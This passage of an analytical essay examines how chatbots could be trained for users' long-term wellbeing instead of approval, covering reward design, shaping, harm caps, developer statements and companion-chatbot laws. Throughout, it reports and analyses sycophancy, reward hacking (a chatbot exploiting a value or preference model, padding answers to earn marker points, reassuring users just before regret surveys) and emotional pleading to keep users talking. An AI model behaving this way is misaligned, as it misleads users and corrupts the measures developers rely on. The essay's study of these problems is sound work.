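Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, which differ greatly in cost. Their example of the user who keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals shows how each would work. Suppose the chatbot can give her either a reassuring reply, "They're probably just busy," or an open one, "Waiting is hard. He could be busy or losing interest, and I can't tell which. What would you like to ask him?"

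The cheapest signal scores each reply on behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing. The scores here are invented, but the three markers come from the paper:

| | Reassuring reply | Open reply |
|---|---|---|
| Helps her tolerate ambiguity | 0 | 1 |
| Invites her to take another perspective | 0.5 | 1 |
| Keeps support separate from endorsement | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total for the markers | 0.5 | 2.5 |
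| Predicted approval | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If the reward is approval plus *k* times the marker total, the open reply gets the higher reward whenever *k* is above 0.1. But these scores are the same on the first evening and the twentieth, even though reassuring someone once does little harm. A chatbot could also earn the points by adding "it could mean many things" to every answer. Before training on this reward, researchers would have to check that the markers predict how users fare later.

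A more expensive signal comes from a value model, which reads a conversation so far and predicts how it will turn out. To train one, a developer needs some conversations with known outcomes, and can then score many others without a survey. Suppose the user asks three times, and a month later she rates how clear she is about the relationship, from 0 to 1:

| | Prediction at the start | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | Her rating a month later |
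|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring replies | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Open replies | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The first reassurance lowers the value model's prediction by 0.02 and the second lowers it by 0.08, so the model can detect a harmful effect of repetition that the markers do not capture.

The most expensive signal compares whole trajectories, meaning everything a user and the chatbot said to each other over the period, so nobody has to work out which reply made the difference. If one user ends the month thinking "I wish I'd seen it sooner" and another has fewer regrets, training favours the second user's trajectory. If trajectories with open replies led to less regret in 65 of 100 such pairs, the Bradley-Terry formula would give them a score about 0.62 higher.

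Collecting the outcomes is the difficult part. Liang and colleagues simulated 10,000 comparisons for each of their models. To get that many from real users, a developer would need answers from 20,000 people if each appeared in only one pair. At a 10% reply rate, that means surveying 200,000 people. Luck also affects the answers. If the man really was busy and the two are now a couple, reassurance looks like excellent advice. Randomly assigning reply styles would even this out across many users. Without random assignment, people with promising relationships might receive more reassurance, and the chatbot would learn that reassurance works.

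### Shaping the reward

A rating that arrives after a month gives training very little to go on during the conversation. Potential-based shaping, a technique from 1999 that Anderson and colleagues recommend for this problem, spreads the information over the individual replies. It replaces the reward *r* for each step with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here *s* is the situation before the reply, *s′* is the situation after it, and γ is the discount factor. The potential, Φ, is an estimate of how promising a situation is, and the value model's predictions can serve as that estimate. Φ is zero once everything is over. With γ = 1 and the final rating as the only original reward, the example gives:

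| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring replies | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Open replies | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.20 |

The totals differ by 0.50, the gap between the final ratings of 0.80 and 0.30. Every prediction except the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and the first is the same for both styles. A poor value model can therefore slow training, but it can't change which behaviour earns the most in the end.

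For the same reason, shaping can't fix a bad objective. Suppose *r* is approval, scored at 0.8 for each reassuring reply and 0.6 for each open one. Three reassuring replies total 2.4, and three open ones total 1.8. Shaping with the same predictions subtracts 0.60 from both totals, leaving 1.8 and 1.2, so reassurance still scores 0.6 higher. A developer who added a wellbeing predictor to an approval reward in this way would train the same approval-seeking chatbot, perhaps a little faster. To train for wellbeing, the developer would have to include the later outcome in *r* itself.

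A developer could skip the surveys and use the value model's prediction as the reward. The chatbot could then learn to exploit the value model's mistakes, as the twelfth version of Meta's social chatbot did with its preference model.

### Putting a cap on harm

Anderson and colleagues also want developers to set limits on particular failures, including unjustified agreement and manipulation. In constrained training, the developer maximises approval while keeping a measured harm *H* at or below a cap *c*. A common method is to maximise

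A − λ(H − c)

and to adjust λ along the way, raising it while harm exceeds the cap and lowering it, but never below zero, while harm is under the cap.

In the earlier invented example, approval peaks at a warmth of 0.5 and wellbeing at 0.2. If *H* is the wellbeing lost compared with the best level, it equals (w − 0.2)², or 0.09 at the most popular setting. With *H* capped at 0.04, training would settle at a warmth of 0.4 and a λ of 0.5, lowering approval only slightly. The developer has to decide how much harm is tolerable, which is easier to explain to outsiders than a choice of λ.

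But the cap limits only measured harm, and an average can obscure harm concentrated in a small group. If the developer caps the share of users harmed at 2%, a chatbot could harm all of the susceptible 2% in the experiment by Williams and colleagues and still comply. Separate caps for different groups would help if the developer knew which groups to check. The cap also creates no pressure to reduce harm further once it is met.

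In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of safety work in general, arguing that a model can satisfy every safety constraint and still do its users little good. They would reward "scaffolded success", in which an assistant helps someone complete a task and learn to do it alone. The user with the ambiguous messages would then need the chatbot less as she got better at living with uncertainty. Because long-term studies are slow, they suggest looking for early signs, such as changes in a person's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others. These signs need the same validation as the markers for single replies.

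A developer also has to measure more than mood. Denton and colleagues divide wellbeing into four parts: thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. Reassurance might calm the user every night while she gradually stops trusting her own judgment, and a mood questionnaire would record only the calm. Outside personal advice, they cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists had early productivity gains from AI but gradually lost expertise. They note that such evidence usually appears after developers have built the model and seldom influences its training.

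### Objections to a wellbeing mode

Many people would object to a chatbot that decides what is good for them. Anderson and colleagues answer that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and can switch it off, though they concede that defaults and labels still steer people. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish guidance that users authorise from goals that someone else imposes on them.

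Letting users opt in addresses much of the objection, but it also limits what the mode can achieve. Most people in the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the sycophantic chatbot, and such users may never turn on a coach. Those who do could turn it off late at night, when they most want reassurance. A provider could delay the change until the next day, which would protect the decision the user made when calm but leave her with less control that night. Voluntary use also complicates evaluation, because people who choose a coach may already be better at handling criticism. To find out whether the mode works, a provider would have to offer it to a random half of users and compare the two halves, including those who declined the offer.

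A harder problem is whose idea of wellbeing the developer should use. Standards differ between cultures, and Denton and colleagues want developers to state openly whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. Letting users set their own goals avoids the need for a single standard, and suits someone who wants to drink less or finish a degree. It works less well for a man who wants to stop feeling guilty about how he treated his sister, since the chatbot could meet his goal by persuading him that she deserved it. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to other people. The developer would then have to judge a quarrel after hearing only one side, and would rely partly on its own values to do so.

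Follow-up surveys also raise a privacy problem, because they ask about regret, relationships and mental health. The paper proposes keeping them voluntary and minimal. It adds that companies already optimise for engagement data that nobody audits, which is true but doesn't make another collection of intimate data safe. The risk depends on how a developer uses the answers. A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot needs to know only which version each respondent had, but one training on trajectories must link the answers to the conversations. Anderson and colleagues also want the mode to watch for patterns such as repeated reassurance-seeking, lost sleep and growing distress, which means analysing personal conversations over a long period.

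A chatbot trained to reduce the regret users report in surveys could learn to tell them, just before a survey, that their decisions were wise. Sharma and colleagues found that people who had adopted a false belief tended to stay satisfied, so low regret may mean only that the chatbot was convincing. Anderson and colleagues propose using follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have validated them. A developer could also keep some measures out of training, such as how often users see their friends. If regret fell while users saw less of their friends, the developer would have reason to doubt the improvement.

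Some developers may think product design is enough, since it is quicker to change than a model. The evidence for this view is better than Anderson and colleagues allow. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a system prompt alone removed more than half of Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures. But a quarter of the conversations still failed, and in the study by Kirk and colleagues, simulated users easily got models to drop a style set by written instructions. Anderson and colleagues expect a model trained for approval to keep working against any product features built around it, but some features, such as reminders to take a break, appear regardless of what the model has learned.

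### What developers say they aim for

Anthropic's stated aims come closest to the proposal. The company trains its chatbot using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. Under the constitution, Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic, and should not encourage reliance that a person would reject on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but if someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while encouraging them to have other sources of support. Claude should be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them.

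This differs from a wellbeing mode in two ways. It applies to everyone by default, so Claude has to infer when a user would want a coach. Its standard is a written description of good behaviour, which a model can match even if nobody knows how its users are doing a month later.

OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. In a summary of an earlier version, OpenAI described the default style as warm, empathetic and helpful, and said it could be adapted.

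In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) addressed engagement more directly. It said the company cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that "less time in the product" is often a good sign. OpenAI also introduced break reminders in long sessions. For questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, it planned to have ChatGPT help users think instead of giving an answer, in effect making the collaborator the default for such decisions.

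In the same statement, OpenAI said it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits can't prove this, just as they can't for social media feeds. By October the company also had a target for increasing daily users. A team can pursue that target and shorter sessions at the same time, because a user who opens the app every evening for two minutes of reassurance counts toward both.

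ChatGPT's tone settings do not offer the choice that Anderson and colleagues have in mind. A user who selects less warmth gets plainer wording, but OpenAI has trained the model in the same way. A coach would have to behave differently over a whole conversation, for instance by pointing out that the user is asking for the fifth time.

### Whether the aims changed the models

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is the clearest published case of a stated aim affecting training. It identified about 38,000 conversations, from a sample of a million, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall and in 25% of those about relationships. Conversations about relationships were 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user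 pushed back, twice the rate in those without pushback.

Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship problems that copied the ways users push back. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed the constitution. To test the resulting models, Anthropic had them continue real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic, presenting the earlier replies as the new model's own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions and also improved on other topics.

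Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the drop came from the new training data, because many things change between one model and the next. The signal was also the easiest kind to collect, a score for each reply that didn't take later outcomes into account. The company suggests interviewing people after they have received guidance, which would provide some evidence about those outcomes. In a separate post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic also focuses on the model's behavior, reporting how Claude handles conversations about suicide and how much the company has reduced sycophancy.

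OpenAI's clearest case is a release decision, its withdrawal of the April 2025 update despite good approval figures. In its August statement, OpenAI said it had since changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no results. Neither company's account describes training or holding back a model because of users' wellbeing scores measured weeks later.

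### Laws on engagement design

Lawmakers have begun to restrict some of the same behaviour, mainly for children. Twelve US states have laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in California, Hawaii and New York were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most require reasonable measures to stop chatbots from making minors emotionally dependent and from maximising their engagement, for example with points or rewards.

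California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours during continuous use. The average Talkie user, who spends far less than three hours a day on the app, would never see the reminder. In September 2026, the state added a law requiring chatbot developers to publish yearly assessments of the risks to children and submit to independent audits (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026). Audits could reveal more than a timer does, especially if auditors look at how children fare as well as what chatbots write.

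China's internet regulator went further in draft rules for human-like AI services published in December 2025. The draft would forbid providers from designing services to addict users or replace their social contact. It would also require providers to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use and to make emotional companionship services easy to leave. The exit requirement is directly relevant to chatbots that plead with users not to leave.

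In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) criticises many of the US bills for copying measures from social media that she considers ineffective, such as age checks and blanket bans. With nearly 100 state bills introduced by August, she also expects a patchwork of rules that is hard to follow and protects children poorly. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

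New York's newest law is the most detailed on warmth. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers general chatbots as well as companion apps. For users under 18, it prohibits 12 kinds of feature, including flattery or sycophancy, claims to human emotions or a personal relationship, emotional appeals, and encouragement to keep the chatbot secret. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. Providers must check that a user is an adult before offering any of these features, so adults who want a relationship-seeking chatbot will have to pass an age check.

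Much of the list concerns relationship-seeking behaviour and sycophancy, which fits the evidence that agreement does more harm than tone. But the bill doesn't define flattery, and even an "I'm sorry" in a warm reply to a teenager might count as a claim to have human emotions. The rule on engagement covers only outputs that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails. The ban on emotional appeals would cover a chatbot that pleads "I need you", but probably not one that promises "one more thing", the tactic that kept people talking longest in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues.

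Another clause bars chatbots from using what a minor told them about the minor's wellbeing or personal life in an earlier session, or more than 12 hours before. This makes it harder for a chatbot to build false intimacy by remembering a teenager's secrets. It would also prevent a coaching chatbot from noticing that a 16-year-old had asked for the same reassurance every night for a month.
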